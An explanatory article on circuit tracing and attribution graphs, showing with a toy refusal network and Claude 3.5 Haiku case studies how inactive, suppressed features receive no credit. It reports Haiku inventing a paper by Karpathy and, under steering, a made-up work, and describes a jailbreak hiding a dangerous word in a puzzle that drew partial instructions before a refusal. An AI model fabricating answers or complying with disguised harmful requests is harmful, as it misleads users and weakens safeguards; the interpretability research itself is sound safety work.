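# Inactive features as a blind spot of attribution graphs and circuit tracing

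## How circuit tracing assigns credit inside a language model

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining why a language model produced a particular next word on a particular prompt. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained neural networks. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in its present form in March 2025. The method breaks the model's internal activity into features, which are directions or units that respond to a recognisable concept such as "sport" or "Texas". It then traces credit from the output back through the active features to the words of the prompt. This produces an attribution graph, a diagram for one prompt in which each arrow has a number showing how much one part contributed to another. The graph omits inactive features, even where their inactivity decided the answer.

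### The transformer as a running sum

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The models discussed here are transformers, which first turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) called its embedding, and then pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. The MLP contains the model's neurons, each of which applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs.

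Circuit tracing relies on a way of describing this architecture that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out for very small models. Neither part of a layer overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, so that at any depth the stream equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier parts. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps of layer $l$ at position $t$ as

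$$x_{mid}^{(l,t)} = x_{pre}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}, \qquad x_{pre}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{mid}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}(x_{mid}^{(l,t)}),$$

where $h$ runs over the attention heads, the units within an attention layer that operate in parallel. After the last layer, a final matrix (the unembedding) converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A further function turns the scores into probabilities.

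That last conversion is linear apart from a normalisation step that rescales the vector, so a logit is a sum of contributions. Direct logit attribution therefore multiplies each component's output by a token's unembedding vector to calculate how much the component raised or lowered that token's score. It counts only direct contributions to the output, so a component that affects the output only through later layers will score near zero.

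The same linearity makes it possible to quantify the connection between any two components, however many layers separate them. Multiplying the earlier component's output weights by the later component's input weights gives what Elhage and colleagues call a virtual weight.

An attention head's pattern sets how much each position draws on each earlier position. The head computes this pattern nonlinearly from the text, through its "QK circuit". A separate matrix, its "OV circuit", determines what the head copies and in what form. With the pattern held fixed, the rest of the head's computation is linear.

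### Features, dictionaries and thresholds

Neurons would be the obvious units for a graph, but a single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Interpretability researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse dictionary, to re-describe the activity in cleaner units. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give the general form:

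$$z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}.$$

Here $h$ is the model's activity at some location, each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, and $\tilde{h}'$ is the dictionary's reconstruction of the activity at a target location. Every feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it responds, and a decoder vector, which it writes to the output in proportion to that response. The dictionary has many more features than $h$ has dimensions, often at least 32 times as many. Training pushes the dictionary to reconstruct the activity accurately while using few features at a time.

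The function $f$ determines which features count as active. It is applied to each feature's preactivation, a weighted sum of inputs that can be negative. ReLU, the simplest choice of $f$, keeps positive preactivations and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU gives each feature a threshold above zero, leaves preactivations above it unchanged, and sets the rest to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, JumpReLU turns preactivations of −3, 0.2 and 0.9 into 0, 0 and 0.9, while ReLU would keep the 0.2.

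A sparse autoencoder is a dictionary that reconstructs the same activity it reads. A transcoder instead reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, so it can stand in for the layer. This makes assigning credit much easier, because tracing from an autoencoder feature before an MLP to one after it means going through a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky and colleagues showed that the direct contribution of one transcoder feature to a later one at the same token position is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. Only the activation depends on the prompt. Transcoder features also seemed no harder to interpret than autoencoder features. In a blind comparison on a 410-million-parameter model, the researchers could interpret 41 of 50 random transcoder features and 38 of 50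 autoencoder features.

### Building an attribution graph

The Anthropic method, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out in full, extends this rule to a whole model.

It starts with the training of a cross-layer transcoder. A feature in this kind of dictionary takes its input from the residual stream at one layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one:

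$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}a^{\ell'}.$$

The extra decoders are needed because transcoders trained one layer at a time produce long, repetitive chains. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from per-layer transcoders contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at the first layer. The researchers trained dictionaries for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. The largest, for Haiku, had 30 million features. Typically, on the order of a hundred features are active at a token. In the largest dictionary, the average was 235, or roughly one feature in 130,000.

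Next, the transcoder takes the place of the MLP layers, and the result is the replacement model. On its own it is a rough copy. The best version for the 18-layer model agreed with the original's top choice of next token on half of a set of test prompts (the researchers had left out the easy ones), and its errors compound from layer to layer. So for each prompt they build a local replacement model, which corrects the copy in two ways:

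- At every layer and position they add an error term, the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction of it on that prompt.
- They freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at the values that the original model computed on that prompt.

The correction forces the local model to match the original model's activations and logits exactly, but the local model's internal mechanism could still differ. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

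With attention and normalisation frozen, the only nonlinearity left is the threshold on each feature. Everything between one feature's output and the next feature's preactivation is linear, and this is what makes the arrows of the graph well defined. The graph has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the error terms, and the logits of the likeliest next tokens. An arrow from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

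$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight between the two in the local replacement model. For two features,

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell})^{T}\, J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}.$$

The sum runs over the layers before the target's layer $\ell_t$ to which the source writes. The matrix $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ combines every linear route from the source's position $c_s$ to the target's position $c_t$. At each step, a route either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the signal unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies the signal by the frozen attention weight and the head's OV matrix. In practice, a program computes all the arrows into one target with a single backward pass through the model, with the nonlinear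 parts blocked, and repeats this for each target.

The arrows into a feature add up to its preactivation: $h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$. In an invented example, a "basketball" feature has two sources. A "Michael Jordan" feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5 contributes 2, and a "football" feature with activation 1 and weight −0.3 contributes −0.3. The preactivation is 1.7, which is also the activation if it exceeds the threshold.

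Both corrections leave gaps. Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, and nobody can say what they represent, so a trace that reaches one stops there. When the researchers gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, the model refused. Nearly all the nodes over the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Freezing attention means the graph cannot explain why a head attended to a particular word. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends at "Aunt", the model completes the name. The graph shows "Sally" features feeding the output but does not show that the head attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" preceded it.

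### Pruning, and what a finished graph looks like

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. To decide which to keep, the pruning procedure takes the absolute value of every arrow and rescales the arrows into each node so that they sum to one. If $A$ now stands for the resulting matrix, then

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

gives the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length. The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the logits, and then the arrows that account for about 98% of what remains. This cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of arrows about 500-fold, while the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by about 20%. The cut-off is a matter of judgement. On one acronym prompt the default left 55 nodes with a completeness score of 0.70 (completeness measures how much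 of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph); a looser setting left 236 nodes and scored 0.87.

An analyst then labels the surviving features, mostly by reading the texts that activate them most strongly, and groups similar ones by hand. The 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the finished graph for this prompt has three main paths. They start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", run through features that promote the first letter of each word, and meet in features that promote "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by steering attention, which the graph cannot show.

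### Testing a graph by intervention

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by intervening on the original model and observing what changes. Four techniques recur in this literature.

*Ablation* replaces a component's activation with zero, its average, or its value on another input. If the model's output changes, the model was using that component on that prompt. If the output doesn't change, another component may have compensated for the loss.

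*Steering* pushes a feature to a chosen value, often well outside its normal range. Ameisen and colleagues usually flip a feature's sign instead of zeroing it. When they flipped the features for a number ending in 6 while Haiku was adding 36+59, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95.

In *activation patching*, the experimenter runs the model on two different inputs and copies a component's activation from the first run into the second. If the second run's output moves towards the first's, the component carries information that contributes to the difference between the two outputs.

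*Path patching* narrows the test from a whole component, as in activation patching, to one of its outgoing connections. It replaces the signal along that connection with its value from another run and leaves the component's other outgoing connections unchanged.

The graphs do fairly well under such tests over short distances. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect measured on the second feature when the researchers ablated the first. When they perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way, the two responses pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The steering experiments also froze attention patterns, so they could not detect errors caused by freezing them.

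### The method in late 2026

Anyone can now run circuit tracing on an open model. The circuit-tracer library of Hanna and colleagues handles models of up to 14 billion parameters, and the website Neuronpedia offers the same analysis without programming. Five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published a joint review in 2025. In it, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues counted more than 7,000 graphs made on Neuronpedia and reported that independent groups had reproduced many of the original findings. They cautioned that a graph is an "execution trace" of one prompt, not a general algorithm. *CLT-Forge* (2026) added an open library for cross-layer transcoders.

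Researchers continued to use circuit tracing through 2026. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used circuit-tracer to study whether models plan ahead, tracing back from only the 7,500 most influential features to save memory. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) used the same library to study the simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) changed the graph to show only the differences between a base model and a reasoning model. Researchers have also applied the method to image generators in *DifFRACT* (2026) and to models that take both images and text in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026). The last study still uses the rule of activation times frozen weight and includes only active features as nodes.

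The large laboratories have meanwhile shifted some of their attention elsewhere. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediately useful work (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). At Anthropic, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented an improved "Jacobian lens" in *Circuits Updates*. It reads out the concepts present at a model's intermediate layers without drawing a graph of how they interact. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the Anthropic team's priorities "have shifted substantially". The team had mainly aimed to decompose models completely into interpretable parts. It now favours work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring for misbehaviour that a model does not put into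 words and finding the causes of unwanted actions.

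## Why an inactive feature receives no credit

The blind spot follows from the formula for an arrow, $A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$. If the source's activation $a_s$ is zero, every arrow out of it is zero, no matter how large the virtual weight $w_{s \to t}$ is. Leaving an inactive feature out of the graph therefore changes none of the graph's sums.

The omission also affects active features. Suppose an active feature, the suppressor, keeps another feature inactive through a strong negative connection. Because the inactive feature is not a node, the graph has no edge from the suppressor to it and omits any effect the suppressor had on the output by that route. If the suppressor has no other important route to the output, pruning removes it as well, even if it determined what the model did.

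### A toy network that does not refuse

An invented network with three features makes the arithmetic easy to follow. A default feature, D, pushes towards refusing any request. A suppressor, S, becomes active when the request looks safe. Both feed a refusal feature, R:

$$h_R = D - 2S, \qquad R = \text{ReLU}(h_R), \qquad L_{\text{refuse}} = 1.2\,R, \qquad L_{\text{answer}} = 4.$$

Here $h_R$ is R's preactivation, and the two $L$ terms are the logits for refusing and for answering. The 4 comes from features outside the example.

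On this prompt, D = 5 and S = 4. R's preactivation is 5 − 8 = −3, so R = 0 and the refusal logit is 0. The network answers with a probability of 98%, if answering and refusing are the only two possible outputs. Setting S to zero and changing nothing else raises R to 5 and the refusal logit to 6. This is higher than the answer logit of 4, so the network now refuses with a probability of 88%.

Four common methods for assigning credit from a single run miss this. The table gives the credit each assigns for the refusal logit.

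| Method | Credit to S | Credit to R |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | 0 (no path to the logit) | 0 × 1.2 = 0 |
| Direct logit attribution | 0 (no direct connection) | 0 × 1.2 = 0 |
| Gradient times activation | 4 × (−2 × 0 × 1.2) = 0 | 0 × 1.2 = 0 |
| Integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline | 4 × (average gradient of 0) = 0 | (0 − 0) × 1.2 = 0 |

### How each method arrives at zero

Dunefsky and colleagues described tracing as a recursion that finds the earlier features that contributed most to a target, then repeats the search from each of them. R contributed 0 × 1.2 to the refusal logit, so the recursion never reaches R or searches for its inputs. D and S are active and could appear as nodes in the attribution graph, but they would have no outgoing arrows. Their influence scores are zero, which puts them at the bottom of the ranking used for pruning. Even if an analyst adds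 R to the graph by hand, its arrow to the logit is still zero, and so are the influence scores of D and S.

The pruning pseudocode that Ameisen and colleagues published also weights each logit by its token's probability. The refusal has a probability of 2% here, so paths leading to it would get little weight even if R were slightly active.

A suppressor in a real model may well have other targets, and pruning can then keep it because of its effect on those targets rather than its suppression. Suppose S also feeds the answer logit directly with a weight of 0.1, supplying 0.4 of that logit's value of 4. The graph now includes S as a minor contributor to the answer. Removing S would lower the answer logit to 3.6 and raise the refusal logit to 6, changing the gap between them by 6.4. The graph accounts for 0.4 of that change, or one sixteenth.

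The local replacement model still contains R and its threshold. Zeroing S in that model would turn R on. This information disappears when the software reduces the model to a list of active features and the arrows between them.

**Direct logit attribution**, still used in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), credits a component only with what it writes directly to a logit. R writes nothing, so its credit is zero. S writes to the residual stream, but it affects the refusal logit only through R. *InversionView* (2024) warns that any direct effect the method shows for components like S may be a side effect with no causal role.

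To explain why one output scored higher than another, researchers often apply the method to the difference between the two logits, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes. R still receives no credit, because it adds zero to both logits and therefore zero to their difference.

**Gradient times activation** multiplies each feature's activation by the slope of the output with respect to that feature. By the chain rule, the slope for S is the product of three terms: the weight from S to R (−2), the slope of the ReLU at R's preactivation, and the weight from R to the logit (1.2). R's preactivation is −3, where the ReLU is flat, so the middle term is 0 and S gets zero credit. Lowering S from 4 to 3.9 would raise R's preactivation from −3 to −2.8 and leave the output unchanged. R has a slope of 1.2, but it also gets zero credit because its activation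 is 0.

**Integrated gradients.** This method averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$, then multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

Averaging the slope over a long step, which is meant to get around flat spots, gives zero here. From an all-zero baseline, D and S grow as 5α and 4α, so R's preactivation is 5α − 8α = −3α. This is never positive, so R never turns on and its output stays flat.

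The all-zero baseline removes the default along with the suppressor. If the baseline is instead D = 5 and S = 0, R's preactivation is 5 − 8α, which stays positive until α = 0.625. The credit to S is then 4 × 0.625 × (−2.4) = −6, which matches the amount by which S lowered the refusal logit. But to choose that baseline, an analyst must already suspect S and know to hold D fixed, and the calculation then compares two states of the network.

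The usual checks that attributions add up to the correct total would not reveal the omission. The arrows into the refusal logit should add up to 0, and they do. The integrated gradients should add up to the change in output between baseline and input, which is also 0.

### Credit vanishes when suppression is complete

The single-run methods can detect suppression as long as it is incomplete. In the next table, D stays at 5 and S varies. The last column shows the true effect of S, which is the refusal logit with S present minus 6, the logit without S.

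| S | Preactivation of R | Refusal logit | Gradient × activation for S | True effect of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.6 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.2 | −4.8 | −4.8 |
| 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.24 | −5.76 | −5.76 |
| 2.6 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| 4 | −3 | 0 | 0 | −6 |

While R is even slightly active, the credit to S is exactly right. Between S = 2.4 and S = 2.6, it jumps from −5.76 to 0, although the network's output hardly changes. A suppressor therefore loses all its credit when it silences a feature completely. Integrated gradients from zero gives the same column because the network has no bias terms, the constants that many networks add to a preactivation.

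A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 would move the jump a little earlier, since R would already be inactive at S = 2.4.

### An older problem in attribution

Researchers who study which inputs drive a network's output ran into this problem about a decade ago. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) objected to gradient methods because "a ReLU that does not fire can still carry information". Their example is a network with two inputs and one ReLU. When both inputs are 0, the ReLU has an activation of 2 and the output is 0.5. When both are −1, the ReLU is off and the output is 0.1. Changing the inputs from 0 to −1 lowers the output, yet the gradient for each input at −1 is zero.

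Their remedy, DeepLIFT, uses differences instead of slopes. The user picks a reference input, and the method records every unit's activation on it. It then assigns each unit a share of the change in output between the reference and the actual input. In the example, DeepLIFT assigns one third of the 0.4 drop to one input and two thirds to the other. The researchers also trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contain two specific short patterns. On the sequence they displayed, gradient times input missed one of the patterns and DeepLIFT found both.

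*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) turned the objection into a requirement called Sensitivity(a). If an input and a baseline differ in one feature and lead to different predictions, that feature must receive non-zero credit. The paper's counterexample for gradients is the function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$ with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 because, as in the toy network, a unit turns off. With the ReLU off at $x = 2$, the slope is zero, so the gradient method gives $x$ no credit for the rise.

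"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" proposed integrated gradients to satisfy the axiom. In the paper's own example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the credit is 2 × 0.5 = 1. In the toy network, the method still satisfies the axiom but gives S no credit. Whether the axiom requires credit for S depends on the baseline. The all-zero baseline differs from the input in two features, D and S, and produces the same refusal logit, so the axiom does not require any.

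Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, made the same point about their revised DeepLIFT. They noted that gradient times input has a hidden reference of all zeros, and advised users to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They also added a rule, RevealCancel, for cases where positive and negative inputs cancel inside a unit. It measures the effect of the positive inputs with and without the negative ones and takes the average, then does the same for the negative inputs. In the toy network, with an all-zero reference, the calculation for R is

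$$\Delta R^{+} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(5 - 0) + (0 - 0)\big] = 2.5, \qquad \Delta R^{-} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0 - 0) + (0 - 5)\big] = -2.5.$$

Multiplying by 1.2 gives D a credit of +3 and S a credit of −3 for the refusal logit. With the same reference, DeepLIFT's simpler Rescale rule gives both a credit of zero.

RevealCancel, a rule that can expose a cancelled refusal, has existed since 2017 and does not need a carefully chosen reference. However, Shrikumar and colleagues cautioned that it may credit a unit's inputs even when the unit stays below its threshold because those inputs are just noise. On simulated DNA data, they got cleaner results by using RevealCancel only in a late layer and the Rescale rule in the earlier, pattern-detecting layers. A transcoder has millions of inactive features, and for most of them a small positive input cancelled by a small negative one probably means nothing.

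Any list of one score per feature is also limited in what it can express. Ideally, the scores of any group of features would add up to the change in output from removing that group. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved that none of the methods they compared, including DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, can achieve this for groups of every size unless the model behaves linearly. The toy network shows why. Removing D does not change the refusal logit, so D's score should be 0. Removing S raises the logit by 6, so S's score should be −6. Removing both does not change it, so the two scores should add up to 0, but they add up to −6. RevealCancel's scores of +3 and −3 do add up to 0, but they understate the effect of S when D is present.

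Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) discuss the same problem in language models in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, a paper on measuring how much each word of a prompt contributes to the next word. Their example is $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at the point (0, 0), where the preactivation is −2. Both gradients are zero there, yet raising $x_1$ to 2.1 turns the unit on. Integrated gradients from the baseline (−1, −1) also gives zero, because the preactivation stays negative along the whole path. They add that the smoother activation functions in many language models have almost the same defect, since their slopes are tiny, though not zero, at strongly negative preactivations.

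HETA scores a word by combining three quantities: how much information attention carries from that word to the output, how sharply the output curves as the word's embedding changes (the Hessian, or matrix of second derivatives), and how far the output probabilities move when the word is masked. The curvature term can help with smooth functions but not with an inactive ReLU, which is flat and so has no curvature. In the toy network, only the masking term would register S. Masking the word that activates S would move the output distribution by about 2.0 nats of KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. But masking a word requires running the model again on an altered prompt.

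Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on 2,000 paragraphs, each joining an irrelevant story passage to one that answers a question. HETA put a larger share of its credit on the relevant passage than nine other methods did. This is evidence that HETA can find important words, but it is not designed to identify inactive features inside the model.

### The assumption behind the graph

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged the limitation when they introduced circuit tracing. They wrote that the method assumes inactive features play no part in producing a response, but that "this need not be the case", because a feature's inactivity may be crucial to a response if other features suppressed it. In their example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names switch off a group of "can't answer" features.

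They made the assumption anyway because sparsity keeps the graphs manageable. The computation needed for a graph grows in proportion to the number of active features. With their largest dictionary, a ten-token prompt has about 2,350 active features. Treating every inactive feature as a possible node would raise that number to about 300 million.

Sparsity also lets an analyst start without a hypothesis, because few features are active and the analyst can read through them. Ameisen and colleagues pointed out that an analyst who has a hypothesis about a particular inactive feature can add that feature to the graph, but that this gives up some of the method's main advantage, exploration without hypotheses.

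How often does the assumption fail? Their validation experiments do not settle this. In one, they ablated every feature on 20 prompts and measured how far the output distribution moved. A suppressor like S would stand out in such data as a feature with little influence in the graph and a large effect when ablated. But they reported a correlation averaged over the prompts, and a few suppressors among thousands of features would barely change it. (Influence in the graph did predict the effect of ablation better than a feature's activation or its direct connection to the logit.)

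In the experiment that produced the rank correlation of 0.72, the researchers divided the effect of each ablation by the target feature's original activation. An inactive target has an original activation of zero, so the measure cannot include it. The researchers noted that the graph's predictions could be wrong if, for example, inactive components switch on after an ablation and dampen its effect. The experiments support the graph's description of how active features affect one another, but they do not show how many important features it omits.

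### Is the graph still a correct account?

A defender of attribution graphs could reply that nothing in the toy graph is false. The answer logit is 4 because contributions from certain active features add up to 4. The refusal logit is 0 because nothing contributed to it. R was inactive, and an inactive feature has no effect on anything downstream. On this view, the graph correctly shows what produced the output, and what might have happened is a separate question.

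The graph is enough for someone who wants to know where the answer logit of 4 came from. But people who study refusals usually want to know why the model answered *instead of refusing*. It answered because 4 is greater than 0, so an explanation has to cover the refusal logit of 0 as well as the 4. Saying that nothing contributed to the refusal logit restates the 0 without explaining it.

On prompt A, D = 5 and S = 4, as before. On prompt B, D and S are both 0 because nothing about the request suggests refusing. On both prompts, R is inactive, the refusal logit is 0, and the same features supply the answer logit's 4. After pruning, the two graphs are identical. Yet the network would refuse prompt A if S failed to activate, while S makes no difference on prompt B. An analyst who had only the graphs could not tell which answer depended on a suppressor, and so could not tell whether a safeguard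 was overridden or never engaged.

Ancona and colleagues use an investment example to show how two correct attributions can serve different purposes. Suppose that capital in ten years will be 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another, and that someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The first contributes $105,000 to the total and the second $10,000, but the next dollar should go into the second, where it would become $10 rather than $1.05. An investor who used the contributions to decide where to put more money would therefore earn less. The toy network is harder than this because a small change in S also has no effect, so only a large change reveals what S was doing.

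A better argument for leaving out inactive features is that there are too many to explain. On any prompt, tens of millions of features are inactive, and many of them would have changed the output if forced on. The model did not answer in French or in verse, and nobody wants a graph that explains why it didn't do each of these things. Limiting the graph to active features is at least a clear rule.

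That argument counts against listing every silent feature, but R's silence still matters because D was exciting R and only S kept it inactive. R differs from a feature for French verse in what would happen under a particular change to the prompt or the network. Sundararajan and colleagues observed that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare that outcome with what happens when the cause is absent. In the toy network, the effect attributed to S depends on what else is absent. It is −6 compared with a run in which D is active and S is not, and 0 compared with a run in which neither is active. An analyst who wants to credit S, or to explain R's silence, has to say which comparison they are making.

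## Three cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku where something failed to happen

Anthropic researchers have documented three counterparts of the toy network in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the first, the model did not apologise for lacking an answer. In the second, it did not refuse a harmful request in time, and in the third, it did not attend to the correct option of a multiple-choice question. Each time, the attribution graph omitted the reason, and the researchers had to find it by other means.

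Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists it as retired since February 19, 2026. Newer Haiku models are still active, but the experiments below did not include them.

The first two cases come from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which applied circuit tracing to a range of Haiku's behaviours. The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. They call their examples existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample". The cases can therefore show that an inactive feature sometimes determines what a large model does, but not how often this happens. The sample may underrepresent such cases, because a tool that omits inactive features will tend to fail on prompts where those features matter. It may also overrepresent them, because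 all three cases involve a model declining to help, where researchers have a clear idea of what should happen and can easily notice when it doesn't.

### An apology that the model did not make

When a user asks for a one-word answer to which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku outputs "Basketball" with 99.9% probability. When the user asks about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers invented, Haiku begins an apology with 99.7% probability and writes that it has no record of him. The apology comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", outside any conversation, Haiku continues with "Pickleball".

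Lindsey and colleagues first traced the apology. Features related to sport pushed the model towards naming one, but a group of "can't answer" features pushed harder against it. These features respond when an assistant says that it lacks information or questions the premise of a request. Their input came directly from features that respond to almost any conversation between a human and an assistant, which suggests that they are on by default and that something has to turn them off before Haiku can answer. They also received input from a group of "unknown name" features. Those seemed to be on by default too, since their own input came from the pieces of the name and from a general feature for first names.

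An ordinary graph of the Jordan answer does not show what turned the "can't answer" features off. It traces "Basketball" back to features for Jordan and to a more general path from the word "sport". To find out what turned them off, the researchers took the "can't answer" features they had found on the Batkin prompt and traced their inputs on the Jordan prompt. All of them were inactive or weaker than on the Batkin prompt. The negative input came from features for Michael Jordan and from "known answer" and "known entity" features, which respond to questions about people and things the model probably has information about.

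This case is close to the toy network, with the conversation features as the default D, the "known answer" features as the suppressor S, and the "can't answer" features as R. But the researchers could look up R's inputs only because they had identified R from a second prompt, on which it was active.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* then tests the account by changing the features in the original model. The results below come from its figures, with the strength of each change given as a multiple of the feature group's reference activation.

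| Prompt | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | Begins an apology (99.7%) |
| Batkin | Suppress "can't answer" (−10×) | Names a sport; "Chess" is likeliest (39%) |
| Batkin | Activate "known answer" (+5×) | "Chess" (51%); apology falls to 9% |
| Batkin | Suppress "unknown name" (−20×) | "Chess" (88%) |
| Jordan | None | "Basketball" (99.9%) |
| Jordan | Activate "can't answer" (+20×) | Begins a refusal (54%); "Basketball" falls to 34% |
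| Jordan | Suppress "known answer" (−20×) | Hedging words such as "Hypothetical" and "Underspecified" |
| Jordan | Activate "unknown name" (+20×) | "Basketball" (99%) |

Five of the six interventions fit the account, but the last does not. Activating the "unknown name" features should have excited the "can't answer" features and produced a refusal, but the "can't answer" features stayed at about 8% of their reference level. Stronger steering broke the model before it produced a refusal. One possible reason is that the "known answer" features were still fully active and outweighed the extra push, just as a modest increase in D would leave R inactive in the toy network while S is large. The experiment does not test this explanation, and the comparison is imperfect because the push was twentyfold rather than modest.

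The intervention strengths are also a problem for the successful experiments. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged that the strengths were "quite high" compared with the features' activations on the original prompts, and concluded that they had found only some of the features and connections in the mechanism. The experiments show that these features can turn the apology on and off, but are weaker evidence that the features mainly control it at their natural strength.

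The same circuit may explain some fabricated answers. When the researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper on image classification that he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, it replied that it could not confidently name one. None of the "known answer" features was active for Batson. Activating them at 5× made Haiku describe him as a researcher with several papers, but it still gave no title. At 15× it credited him with an invented work called "The Batson Principle".

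For Karpathy, several of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than on the Jordan prompt, and they inhibited the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features. Suppressing the "known answer" features strongly enough made those two groups more active and eventually led Haiku to decline. It seems that Haiku recognised the name, and that this was enough to turn off its default apology even though it could not reliably recall a paper. A graph that starts from the false title can help explain why Haiku chose that paper, since both the paper and Karpathy are associated with deep learning, but not why it gave a title at all.

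### Default circuits and missing inputs

Lindsey and colleagues noticed several of these "default" circuits, in which a response is on unless contrary evidence turns it off. In another example from their paper, Haiku refused, with its usual apology, to write an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which release a toxic gas when mixed. In the graph, the features for the assistant role and for refusal inhibited a group of features that promote warnings to the user. When the researchers suppressed the features for the human and assistant roles, Haiku opened with a safety warning in capital letters.

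Here the graph did show the suppression, because the warning features were still active enough to be nodes. In the toy network, too, a suppressor receives attribution until it silences its target completely.

A response can also fail to appear without any suppressor, because it received too little positive input. In *Circuit Vignette*, Kauvar (2025) gave Haiku the role of a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. Haiku replied that it didn't know, although it answered correctly without the role. Features for playing a child promoted "I don't know", together with a feature for problems that cannot easily be solved. When the question was about the square root of 25, this second feature was inactive and Haiku, still in the role, gave an answer. Forcing the feature on made a refusal more likely.

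A refusal feature may therefore be inactive because something suppressed it or because something that normally excites it was missing. The next case seems to be mostly the second kind.

### A refusal that did not start

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Lindsey and colleagues studied one that asked for dangerous instructions but hid the crucial word in a puzzle. Haiku solved the puzzle, wrote the word, gave a sentence of partial instructions, then broke off and refused. When the researchers made the same request openly, Haiku refused at once.

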